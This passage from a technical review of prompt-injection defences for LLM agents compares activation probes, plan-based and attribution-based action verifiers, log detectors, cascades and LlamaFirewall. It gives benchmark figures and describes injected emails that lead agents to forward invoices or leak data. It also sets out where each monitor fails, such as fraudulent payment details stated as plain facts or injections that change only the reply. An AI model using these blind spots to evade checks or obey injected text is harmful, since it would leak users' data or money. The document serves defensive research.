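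They then added clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. The table gives medians over the six models. A probe flags any input it scores above 0.5.

| | Standard probe, training applications | Retrained probe, training applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
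| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes detect something about the injection itself. Against clean twins, the classifier based on conversation statistics reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.75 in the training applications, compared with 0.87 for the probes. But the standard probes also flagged most harmless inputs that shared the attack's position or formatting. Adding clean twins to the training data mainly reduced the false alarms due to position, while adding look-alikes mainly reduced those due to formatting, so both were necessary.

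These false-alarm rates depend heavily on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in a new application, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the retrained probe caught 74%. With a threshold chosen on the training applications, the standard probe caught 80% and the retrained probe 82%. In new applications, retraining mainly reduced false alarms and did not consistently catch more attacks.

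It is also unclear how much better detection gets when a detector reads activations instead of just the text. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the retrained probe. In new applications, the classifier caught 87% of successful attacks when its threshold was set on those applications. With the threshold carried over from training, it caught only 38%, while the retrained probe caught 82%. The probe's main advantages were that its threshold transferred better and that it caught more plain-text attacks. All these results come from AgentDojo, which repeats the same few attack formats, so counting words may work less well elsewhere.

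### Recognising an injection and following it

In new applications, the attacks the retrained probe missed were often attacks the agent had ignored. The agent running Qwen3.5-9B followed 49% of the attacks the probe caught but only 8% of those it missed. Two of the six models showed little or no such difference. Some probes may therefore partly measure an injection's effect on the model, even though their training labels recorded only whether an injection was present.

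Gupta and Tembey tested five methods on 2,000 attacks against each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Another LLM judged that 800 of the attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. PIShield is a linear probe trained to recognise injected prompts. J-lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and a probe then looks for concepts related to attacks. The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the model's representation of outside text resembles that of a system message. The exposure probe is the one from Dong and colleagues.

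The table shows how well each method distinguished successful and unsuccessful attacks from harmless inputs (AUROC).

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
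| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, so signals of recognition are strongest when an attack fails. A model that follows an injection has to draw on the attacker's text, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that.

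The successful and unsuccessful attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were failed attacks that the researchers had strengthened using a single recipe, so a detector might have responded to the added wording. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the same pattern appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks had been strengthened this way. The experiment used one prompt format, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to it.

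A more direct way to predict success is to train a probe on attack outcomes. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them. Both use the share of each head's attention that goes to the developer's instructions rather than to the outside data:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{attention to instructions}}{\text{attention to instructions} + \text{attention to data}}$$

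Across six models and four text tasks, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score was much less accurate at predicting which attacks would succeed (AUROC 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe). A single probe trained on outcomes for all inputs, including harmless ones, reached 0.949, so training on outcomes mattered far more than having two probes.

BASIS rejects an input only if both scores are high. In one sentiment-classification test, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks without help. A detector that looked only for injections rejected all 322, even though the model would have completed the user's task correctly. BASIS rejected only 40 of them, but it let through 8 attacks that succeeded. In another test, Qin and colleagues optimised attacks against the second probe, and up to 24% got past it and succeeded. They did not test agents with tools, where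 a wrong prediction could lead to an unauthorised payment rather than a bad translation.

A probe can also read information that has little influence on what the model does next. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a command was an instruction to follow or data to process. They reversed the link between role and formatting in the test data so that the probes couldn't rely on quotation marks. The probes still reached AUROCs of about 0.92 on two models, while a classifier using only length, position and format scored 0.508.

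They then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and copied the part of the activations that encodes this distinction from one run into the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying it at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but copying it at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. A high probe score at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the agent will act on an injection.

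Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in the model's written reasoning. They examined 634 moments at which their probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's context. Gupta and Tembey report that the reasoning explicitly identified the risk in 47.0% of these cases but the model took no defensive action, and that in another 30.9% the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, while utility without attacks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Giving the warning at every step reduced the attack success rate about as much, to 3.6%, but lowered utility to 54.3%.

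## Verifiers that check the agent's actions

Action verifiers look for tool calls the user didn't ask for, which an injection must produce to make an agent misuse its tools. They depend much less on the email's wording than text filters do, and most don't need access to the model's activations.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's mail. The agent calls a tool that returns the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward an invoice to an outside address. The agent then proposes a call to the forwarding tool. Summarising mail doesn't require sending any, so the call is suspicious even if the instruction looks like ordinary business correspondence.

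The hard part is working out which actions a request allows, because users rarely spell out the steps. Meta's AlignmentCheck compares the tool calls with the request directly. Other verifiers write a plan before the agent reads anything, or run the agent again with part of its input removed.

### A plan made without the email

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a separate LLM to plan the task. This planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no retrieved content. It lists the actions the task should need, each with a tool and its arguments. For the mail summary, the list might contain only a call to fetch today's messages. An attacker who controls an email cannot influence the list, because the planner never reads the email.

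PlanGuard then intercepts every call the agent proposes. If the tool and arguments exactly match an entry on the list, the call goes ahead. If the tool is not on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call, so the invoice stays where it is. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another LLM checks whether the difference is harmless, using the user's request, the planned actions, the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for making it. This intent check is necessary because two models often write the same argument differently, such as "last_week" and "lastweek".

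Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the intent checker. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's safety training would not hide the effect of the defence. Without PlanGuard, 56.9% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm and 88.7% of the data-theft attacks succeeded. PlanGuard reduced both rates to zero, with an overall false positive rate of 1.49%. Without the intent check, the false positive rate was 27.0% on one group of cases and 38.0% on the other.

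The zero is weak evidence that the intent check would catch an attacker who kept the right tool and changed the recipient. InjecAgent's attacks generally call for tools that the user's task doesn't need, so the rule about tool names can stop them by itself. PlanGuard may be weakest against an attacker who changes only the recipient, because the agent's stated reason comes from a model that has already read the attacker's text. Gong and Deng argue that misleading the intent check would be difficult in practice, but they did not test this. They also report no utility figures and describe the overhead only as two additional LLM calls.

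A plan written in advance works better for summarizing mail than for dealing with today's mail, which might require a reply, a calendar entry or a payment depending on what the messages say. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed planning a task's tool calls, and the dependencies between them, separately from external data. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retested IPIGuard on AgentDojo with three models and found that it wrongly intervened in 37% to 44% of harmless tasks.

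### Tracing an action to the text behind it

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed plan with a prediction that the agent updates as it works. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might use next. If it then chooses an unexpected tool, ActGuard inspects the action more closely but does not block it automatically.

In the mail example, the agent makes its first prediction when it requests the day's messages, before it has read any. It later proposes forwarding the invoice, which it had not predicted. ActGuard splits all the tool outputs so far into chunks of 80 to 180 characters and retrieves the five most relevant to the proposed call. It then measures how much each chunk contributed to the choice of tool.

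Let $\ell(f)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the name of tool $f$, based on the request and everything the agent has read. Let $\ell_{-s}(f)$ be the same quantity with chunk $s$ masked. If $f_t$ is the proposed tool and $f_r$ is the likeliest of the predicted tools, the chunk's score is

$$\Delta(s) = \left[\ell(f_t) - \ell_{-s}(f_t)\right] - \left[\ell(f_r) - \ell_{-s}(f_r)\right]$$

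A positive score means the chunk favours the proposed tool over the expected one. The probabilities come from Llama 3.1 8B, which stands in for the agent's own model.

ActGuard sends the chunks with positive scores and their neighbours to a verifier LLM (GPT-5-mini by default), along with the request, the proposed action and the earlier tool outputs. If the verifier finds an injection, ActGuard masks only the chunks responsible and has the agent choose an action again. It audits the new action in the same way and allows at most two repairs per action. Here the agent would no longer see the attacker's instruction, but it would keep the rest of the mail and go on to write the summary.

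ActGuard checks a call's arguments even if the agent had predicted the tool. It retrieves the chunks that most resemble the addresses, links or commands in the call and sends them to the verifier. Without this step, the ASR on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. The step may also compensate for a weakness in the predictions, since an agent that has read an injection may then predict the attacker's tool.

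Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with 60 harmless tasks and 560 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and some require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the AgentDyn results:

| Agent | Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
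| GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0.0% |

The Gemini figures are odd because a defence should not make an agent five times as successful when there is no attack. Prompt Guard 2, which only filters text, also raised Gemini's utility to 26.7%, so the undefended score is probably unreliable. With DeepSeek, the most capable of the three agents, ActGuard lowered utility by ten percentage points, although attacks seldom succeeded even without it. On AgentDojo, ActGuard reduced the ASR for GPT-4o-mini from 33.9% to 0.4% and left utility without an attack almost unchanged, at 68.0% compared with 67.0%.

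The paper reports the verifier's accuracy on chunks of text, but not how many harmless tasks ActGuard interrupts. GPT-5-mini found 97.4% of the injected chunks, and 87.5% of the chunks it flagged were injected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, only 69.0% of the flagged chunks were injected, and the agent's utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%. A verifier that masks too much legitimate text can therefore make the agent much less useful, even if it misses very few injections.

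ActGuard used about 26% more price-weighted tokens than the undefended agent and took 106 seconds per task instead of 54. The paper attributes these measurements to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the utility and attack success rate listed beside them match the results for GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear which agent the measurements describe.

Wang and colleagues also offer some evidence against fixed plans. On harmless tasks, the step-by-step predictions were right 59% to 72% of the time, compared with only 10% to 16% for plans written at the start. Under attack, the full plans never matched what the agent did. This comparison favours short predictions, because a whole plan has many more chances to be wrong. But two existing defences that restrict the agent in advance also did badly on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, CaMeL completed none of the tasks and DRIFT completed 18.3%, while the undefended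 agent completed 46.7%. The study did not include PlanGuard.

### Repeating the run without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request. If $a$ is the next action, $u$ the request, $h$ the agent's earlier actions and $o$ the tool outputs, then after a successful injection

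$$P(a \mid u, h, o) \approx P(a \mid o)$$

MELON tests for this by running the agent a second time at each step. In the second run, it removes the agent's earlier actions and replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. This masked run should call tools only if the tool outputs contain instructions, and an injection should lead it to make the call the attacker wants. MELON raises an alarm when the original run proposes a call similar to one made in the masked run.

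In the mail example, the masked agent receives the text of the inbox but not the user's request. If it proposes forwarding the invoice to the same address as the original agent did, text in the inbox probably prompted the action.

The two runs may reach the attacker's instruction at different times, because the original agent might finish the summary first. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked runs and compares each new call from the original run with all of them. It turns the calls into short descriptions, converts these into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For an email, it compares only the recipients. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 gave similar results.

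MELON's comparison avoids stopping tasks in which the original agent ignored the injection. A simpler detector that raised an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool would stop those tasks too.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with three models and four attack wordings. With GPT-4o, it reduced the average ASR from 16.1% to 0.2%. Utility fell from 80.4% to 68.0% without an attack and from 69.1% to 58.8% under attack. With the most effective wording, the ASR fell from 51.0% to 1.0% and utility fell from 54.1% to 32.9%. Utility dropped because MELON ends the whole task when it detects an attack. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request to the agent recovered most of the lost utility, with an average ASR of 0.3%.

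MELON stopped 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms identify real security risks. They may be right, but a user who wanted the to-do list done would still count the alarm as a failure. The same problem would arise if a user asked an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests.

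The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It can happen in parallel with the first, so the added delay should be smaller, although the paper does not measure it.

The title describes MELON as a provable defence, but the proof applies to a different version of the system. In that version, $n$ different neutral requests each produce a masked run, and MELON averages the similarity scores. If $\mu$ is the average score for harmless actions and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold, with $\mu < \theta$, then Zhu and colleagues show that

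$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq e^{-2n(\theta - \mu)^2}$$

A similar bound applies to missed attacks. With $\mu = 0.3$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 neutral requests, the probability of a false alarm would be at most about 0.03%. But this requires 100 masked runs per step, and the tested version uses one. The bound also assumes that the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same tool outputs each time.

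### Removing the suspicious text

Causal-attribution methods change outside text to test whether an action depends on it. AgentSentry pauses after each tool output and generates up to four versions of the agent's next decision, without executing any of them. Each version is generated from either the user's request or a fixed question, paired with either the original text or a cleaned copy. The fixed question is whether the retrieved content is meant to control the agent and, if so, which passages are responsible and what action they call for. AgentSentry deletes those passages to make the cleaned copy.

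If the agent proposes forwarding the invoice after reading the original mail but not after reading the cleaned copy, the deleted passage probably caused the action. AgentSentry raises an alarm if cleaning the mail also removes the action that the agent proposed in response to the fixed question, and then lets the agent continue from the cleaned mail. Further rules detect attacks that take effect gradually or several steps later.

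Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry and several other defences on the same 949 attack cases from a newer version of AgentDojo. AttriGuard reruns the agent with a weakened version of the outside text and blocks any call the agent doesn't make again. CausalArmor measures whether a piece of outside text influences a sensitive action more than the user's request does. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal. The table shows results with GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack.

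| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 50.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 56.7% | 30.3% | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| IPIGuard | 71.1% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 44.3% |
| Task Shield | 71.1% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 22.7% |
| CausalArmor | 71.1% | 55.9% | 12.2% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 73.2% | 72.3% | 4.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 76.3% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

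AgentSentry also had an ASR of zero with GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, and interrupted 5.2% and 4.1% of harmless tasks respectively. With no successes in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR extends to 0.39%. The figures for the other defences deserve some caution because a competitor produced them. MELON interrupted 23.7% of harmless tasks in this evaluation but 9.3% in its own paper, with the same agent model and number of tasks.

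Much of AgentSentry's advantage in utility comes from cleaning the text after an alarm and letting the agent continue. On AgentDojo's office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92.3% of tasks under attack this way, but only 55.4% when AgentSentry used the same detector and ended the task after an alarm. The ASR was zero in both cases.

AgentSentry did less well when the injection and the harmful action were further apart. In 96 longer workflows, 11 attacks succeeded (11.5%), and AgentSentry interrupted 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows. With AgentSentry, harmless tasks took 38 seconds instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens, because it has to run its checks before it can rule out an attack.

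### Finding the step in a recorded log

DriftNet, the detector from Pinjari and Saint-Germain, analyzes a log of what the agent has already done. It labels each step as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted. It also gives a verdict on the whole run. If the agent read the email, forwarded the invoice and then wrote the summary, DriftNet should label the first step as the injection point, the second as hijacked and the third as harmless. An investigator would then know which email to distrust and which action to reverse.

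For each step, the log contains the tool, its arguments, the agent's stated reasoning and the tool's output, so DriftNet uses the attacker's text as well as the agent's actions. A sentence encoder converts each step into 768 numbers, and DriftNet adds four more that describe the email addresses and links in the arguments, such as whether a recipient is outside the user's known contacts. A small Transformer with 1.8 million parameters then processes the whole sequence, so it can connect a forwarded invoice to an email the agent read several steps earlier.

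Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on AgentDrift, their collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in which agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The 1,722 test runs used no task templates from the training set. DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and identified the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7% of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was 0.983.

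DriftNet wrongly flagged 8 of 525 ordinary harmless runs (1.5%) and 6 of 204 harmless runs with suspicious-looking content (2.9%). It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection. A simple classifier that used suspicious keywords, external addresses and similar features caught 57.9% of the attacks. The classifier did well when every step after the injection served the attacker, but when the agent complied for one or two steps and then returned to the user's task, it caught only 11.1% of attacks, compared with 98.6% for DriftNet.

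Results may well be worse on real logs. Llama 3.3 70B generated every run, and the runs are only 3 to 11 steps long. Each run also belongs to a fictional setting with its own people and companies, and the setting alone predicts whether the run was compromised with 86.9% accuracy. DriftNet processes text containing these names, so it could have used the same clue for its verdicts, although this cannot explain how it finds the right step within a run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

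Eleven of the 12 attacks DriftNet missed involved internal actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, with no sign of an outside recipient. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so some of the misses may be errors in the data.

ASR and utility do not apply to DriftNet, because it never intervenes in a run. The paper gives no processing time per log, but the method needs only a sentence encoder and a small model, with no further LLM calls.

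### What action checks miss

Verifiers that compare only tool calls miss injections that change only the agent's written reply, for example by making it describe an invoice as approved and overdue. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 successful attacks that MELON had missed and found that 48 (73%) achieved their goal through the written reply. Gong and Deng exclude such attacks from PlanGuard's scope because they consider unauthorised actions more likely to cause irreversible damage.

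When MELON compared the agent's written replies as well as its tool calls, the ASR under the most effective attack wording rose from 1.0% to 17.3%, because the two runs can phrase their replies differently even when they make the same harmful call. AgentSentry has a better chance of catching a false summary, since its fixed question is about the retrieved text itself. In one AgentDojo case, hotel reviews contained an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. The undefended agent made all the right tool calls but added the recommendation to its answer. With AgentSentry, the instruction was removed and the recommendation did not appear.

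Verifiers also have trouble detecting harmful actions that fit the request, such as a payment to a false account. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in an email. The planner can predict a payment but cannot determine the correct account.

ActGuard can trace the account number back to the email, but this does not show whether the number is genuine. Its verifier is instructed to treat payment details in a bill as legitimate when the user has asked to pay the bill. The agent needs this rule to pay ordinary bills, but the rule also lets through a fraudulent invoice that contains no suspicious instruction. AgentSentry has the same weakness. In a test with attacks tailored to its design, it stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent. The two it missed both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there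 was no instruction for it to remove.

An attacker can also change what the agent sends without changing the recipient. In half of AgentSentry's 96 longer workflows, the agent was supposed to send a message to an authorised recipient, but the injection made it collect additional information to include. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded, compared with 43 without the rule that tracks gradual changes over several steps. The final call to the email tool looked legitimate, and the evidence of an attack was in what the agent had read beforehand.

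PlanGuard, ActGuard, MELON and AgentSentry check each action before it runs, so they can stop the invoice from leaving the mailbox. DriftNet reads the log afterwards and can only report that the invoice has left. An administrator may be able to restore a deleted calendar entry from the log, but cannot take back a document that the attacker has read. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running DriftNet on the log as it grows, but they expect it to identify the injection only after the first hijacked action, which is too late if that action forwards the invoice.

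## Running a text filter and an action check together

Running a text filter and an action verifier together should stop more attacks than running either alone, because the verifier can catch injections worded like ordinary business email and the filter can catch ones that change only the agent's written reply. The gain depends on how the software combines their alarms and how often both miss the same attack.

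### Three arrangements

The software can block when either check fires, or only when both do. It can also use a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and a costly one examines only what the cheap one flags. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the miss rates of the two checks (1 minus the TPR) and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false positive rates. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

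| Arrangement | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either fires | $m_1 m_2$ | $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$ |
| Block only if both fire | $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$ | $f_1 f_2$ |
| Cascade | $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$ | $f_1 f_2$ |

Suppose a text filter misses 30% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, an action check misses 20% and flags 2%, and their errors are independent. A system that blocks an item when either one flags it misses 6% of attacks and blocks about 3% of harmless items. If it blocks only when both flag the item, it misses 44% of attacks and blocks 0.02% of harmless items.

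A cascade has the same formulas as requiring both alarms, because the costly check can only confirm or cancel an alarm from the cheap one. The difference is in cost and in where the developer sets the first threshold. If $\pi$ is the share of items with an injection, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the checks, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + \left[\pi(1-m_1) + (1-\pi)f_1\right] c_2$$

In the example, the developer might lower the filter's threshold until it misses only 5% of attacks but flags 10% of harmless items. The cascade then misses 24% of attacks, compared with 20% for the action check alone. It flags 0.2% of harmless items and runs the costly action check on about a tenth of them. This kind of cascade saves money and removes false alarms, but it cannot catch any attack that the action check would miss.

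These formulas apply only if both checks are measured on the same unit, but a text filter scores tool outputs and an action verifier scores actions. The simplest common unit is the whole task, which counts as flagged if either check fires at any point. The miss rates should also cover only attacks that would have succeeded, because those are the ones an action verifier can detect.

Another practical drawback of requiring both alarms is that the filter can't drop a suspicious email when it arrives, because the action check hasn't run yet. The software has to record the filter's alarm, let the agent read the email, and wait for the agent to act.

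### Correlated errors

Two checks often have trouble with the same attacks. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps of a security agent each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both steps would fail in 0.25% of cases and at least one would fail in 9.75%. The measured correlation between them works out to about 0.3, so both fail in 1.67% of cases and at least one fails in 8.33%.

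For two checks with these miss rates, blocking when either fires would miss nearly seven times as many attacks as the independence formula predicts, while requiring both to fire would miss slightly fewer than predicted. If both checks flag the same harmless emails, blocking when either fires interrupts fewer tasks than predicted. The share of attacks that both checks miss cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates, however strong the correlation.

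The two checks' errors can be correlated simply because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are blatant, and each check misses 10% of them. The other half use ordinary language, and the filter misses 90% of these while the action check misses 30%. Overall, the filter misses 50% of attacks and the action check misses 20%, so if their errors were independent overall, 10% of attacks would get past both. Instead, 14% do, even though the errors are independent within each half.

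Checks from different developers may not fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of rule-based and LLM checks on agents' actions, cites earlier work in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both got wrong. It also cites Knight and Leveson, who found long before LLMs that separately written versions of the same program do not fail independently.

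Checks that work in different ways may share fewer errors, but a small overlap doesn't show that their errors are independent. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that only 23% of errors overlapped between two kinds of prompt classifier, and concludes that they fail on different inputs. If each classifier erred independently on 5% of inputs, however, both would be wrong on under 3% of the inputs that at least one got wrong, so a 23% overlap can indicate a substantial correlation.

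Correlation is also hard to measure for a very good detector, because it has so few misses to compare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested jailbreak defences, including a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks on one target. Its measured correlation with every other defence was near zero, but this is weak evidence that their failures are independent.

### What a cascade can and cannot save

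*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) traces cascades back to Viola and Jones (2001), who used them to find faces in images. Cascades suit prompt-injection detection because nearly all tool outputs are harmless and the best detectors are expensive. The activation probes described earlier can serve as the first stage. According to Kale and Vishwanath, putting probes for other risks in front of larger classifiers has cut costs by more than an order of magnitude. Each false alarm from the probe reduces that saving because it triggers the second check.

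*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a cascade on legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, screened every contract and sent the ones it flagged to a frontier model. The cascade caught 90.0% of the injections and had no false positives. Using Haiku alone, and accepting only flags with at least 95% confidence, caught 84.4% with a false positive rate of 0.53%, and cost only 0.02 cents less per contract than the cascade.

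The gap was much wider on a control set of harmless text addressed to software. Haiku flagged 65.0% of these cases even at the stricter threshold, while the cascade flagged none. If a model gives high scores to a whole class of harmless text, using a better model can fix the problem, but raising the threshold can't.

In another design, the first stage can allow a prompt as well as block it when the decision is easy. GuardChain, the system in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, starts with a search for known patterns and then runs a small classifier. Each stage blocks or allows a prompt unless the score is within 0.15 of that stage's threshold, in which case the prompt goes to the next stage and eventually to a larger model. Narrowing this band reduces calls to the large model but increases missed attacks.

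This design works poorly if the first stage gives very low scores to the injections it misses, as the three text classifiers in Biswas's test did. Letting a text filter decide whether an action check runs would be a similar mistake, because an injection in ordinary business language would never reach the check best placed to catch it. Running both detectors and blocking when either fires makes better use of their differences.

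### LlamaFirewall

Meta built a system of this kind. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe an open-source framework that Meta also uses in production. Prompt Guard 2 filters the text, and AlignmentCheck audits what the agent does with it. (A third component, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes.)

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* explains the sequence using the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a review site. An attacker has hidden an instruction on the site to send out the user's chat history. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page before the agent reads it. If the scan flags the page, the software drops the page and the attack ends.

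If Prompt Guard 2 misses the instruction, the page enters the agent's context and the agent may start to follow it. AlignmentCheck monitors the agent's output as the agent produces it. It prompts a general LLM, either Llama 4 Maverick or Llama 3.3 70B, to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's request. Summarising a private chat is unrelated to planning a beach holiday, so AlignmentCheck should halt the agent before it sends anything.

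The two layers overlap only partly. Meta lists both Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck as protection against retrieved text with typical jailbreak wording, but it lists only AlignmentCheck as protection against injections that redirect the agent in plainer language. Only Prompt Guard 2 and a search for fixed patterns cover jailbreaks that the user types. Meta calls AlignmentCheck experimental.

Meta tested the layers on AgentDojo with ten different models as the agent. Gentyala (2025), in *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls*, lists the results:

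| Defence | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than the filter but caused most of the loss of utility. Adding it to the filter lowered utility by 4.3 percentage points, while adding the filter to AlignmentCheck lowered it by 0.4. A developer who already accepts the loss from AlignmentCheck therefore has little reason to leave the filter out.

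To compare the combined result with independence, take only the attacks that succeed without a defence. The filter lets through 43% of them (7.53 out of 17.63) and AlignmentCheck lets through 16%. If they failed independently, the combined ASR would be

$$17.63\% \times \frac{7.53}{17.63} \times \frac{2.89}{17.63} \approx 1.23\%$$

The actual figure of 1.75% is about 40% higher, but well below the 2.89% that would result if the filter caught none of the attacks AlignmentCheck missed. So the two layers probably miss some of the same attacks, though random variation between runs might explain part of the gap.

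More than 82% of the attacks failed with no defence, and LlamaFirewall stopped about 90% of the rest, which brought the ASR down to 1.75%. Neither that 90% nor the overall failure rate of 98.25% is a detection rate, because the test doesn't count alarms on attacks that would have failed anyway. The choice of model can affect the ASR more than the detector does. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested undefended agents in 2024, the ASR ranged from 0.95% for Command-R+ to 47.69% for GPT-4o. Command-R+ had a lower ASR than the agents protected by LlamaFirewall, but it completed only about a quarter of its users' tasks.

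The filter's threshold matters too. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article about the framework, reports another AgentDojo comparison in which Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced the ASR to 3.3%. This matches the result on Meta's model card, from a test that allowed a 3% loss of utility. At that setting, the filter did almost as well as AlignmentCheck, apparently at a lower cost, which makes AlignmentCheck look less valuable. But AlignmentCheck should matter more when an injection reads like normal correspondence, and AgentDojo includes few such attacks.

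### A public contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested combined defences against human attackers in a public contest. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user, who asked an AI assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a topic. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then called its email-sending tool with the recipient and content the organisers had specified.

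The contest had 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions, about 208,000 of them distinct, in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The first phase had 40 versions of the challenge, which combined four retrieval settings, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defences. Participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback on every attempt, so they had more help than most real attackers would have.

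The contest tested four defences, separately and all together. Prompt Shield is a text classifier from Microsoft, and TaskTracker is an activation probe that several of the organisers had developed. The third defence was an LLM judge, and the fourth was Spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. None of them checks the agent's actions, so the contest is evidence about combining defences in general, not about combining a text filter with an action check.

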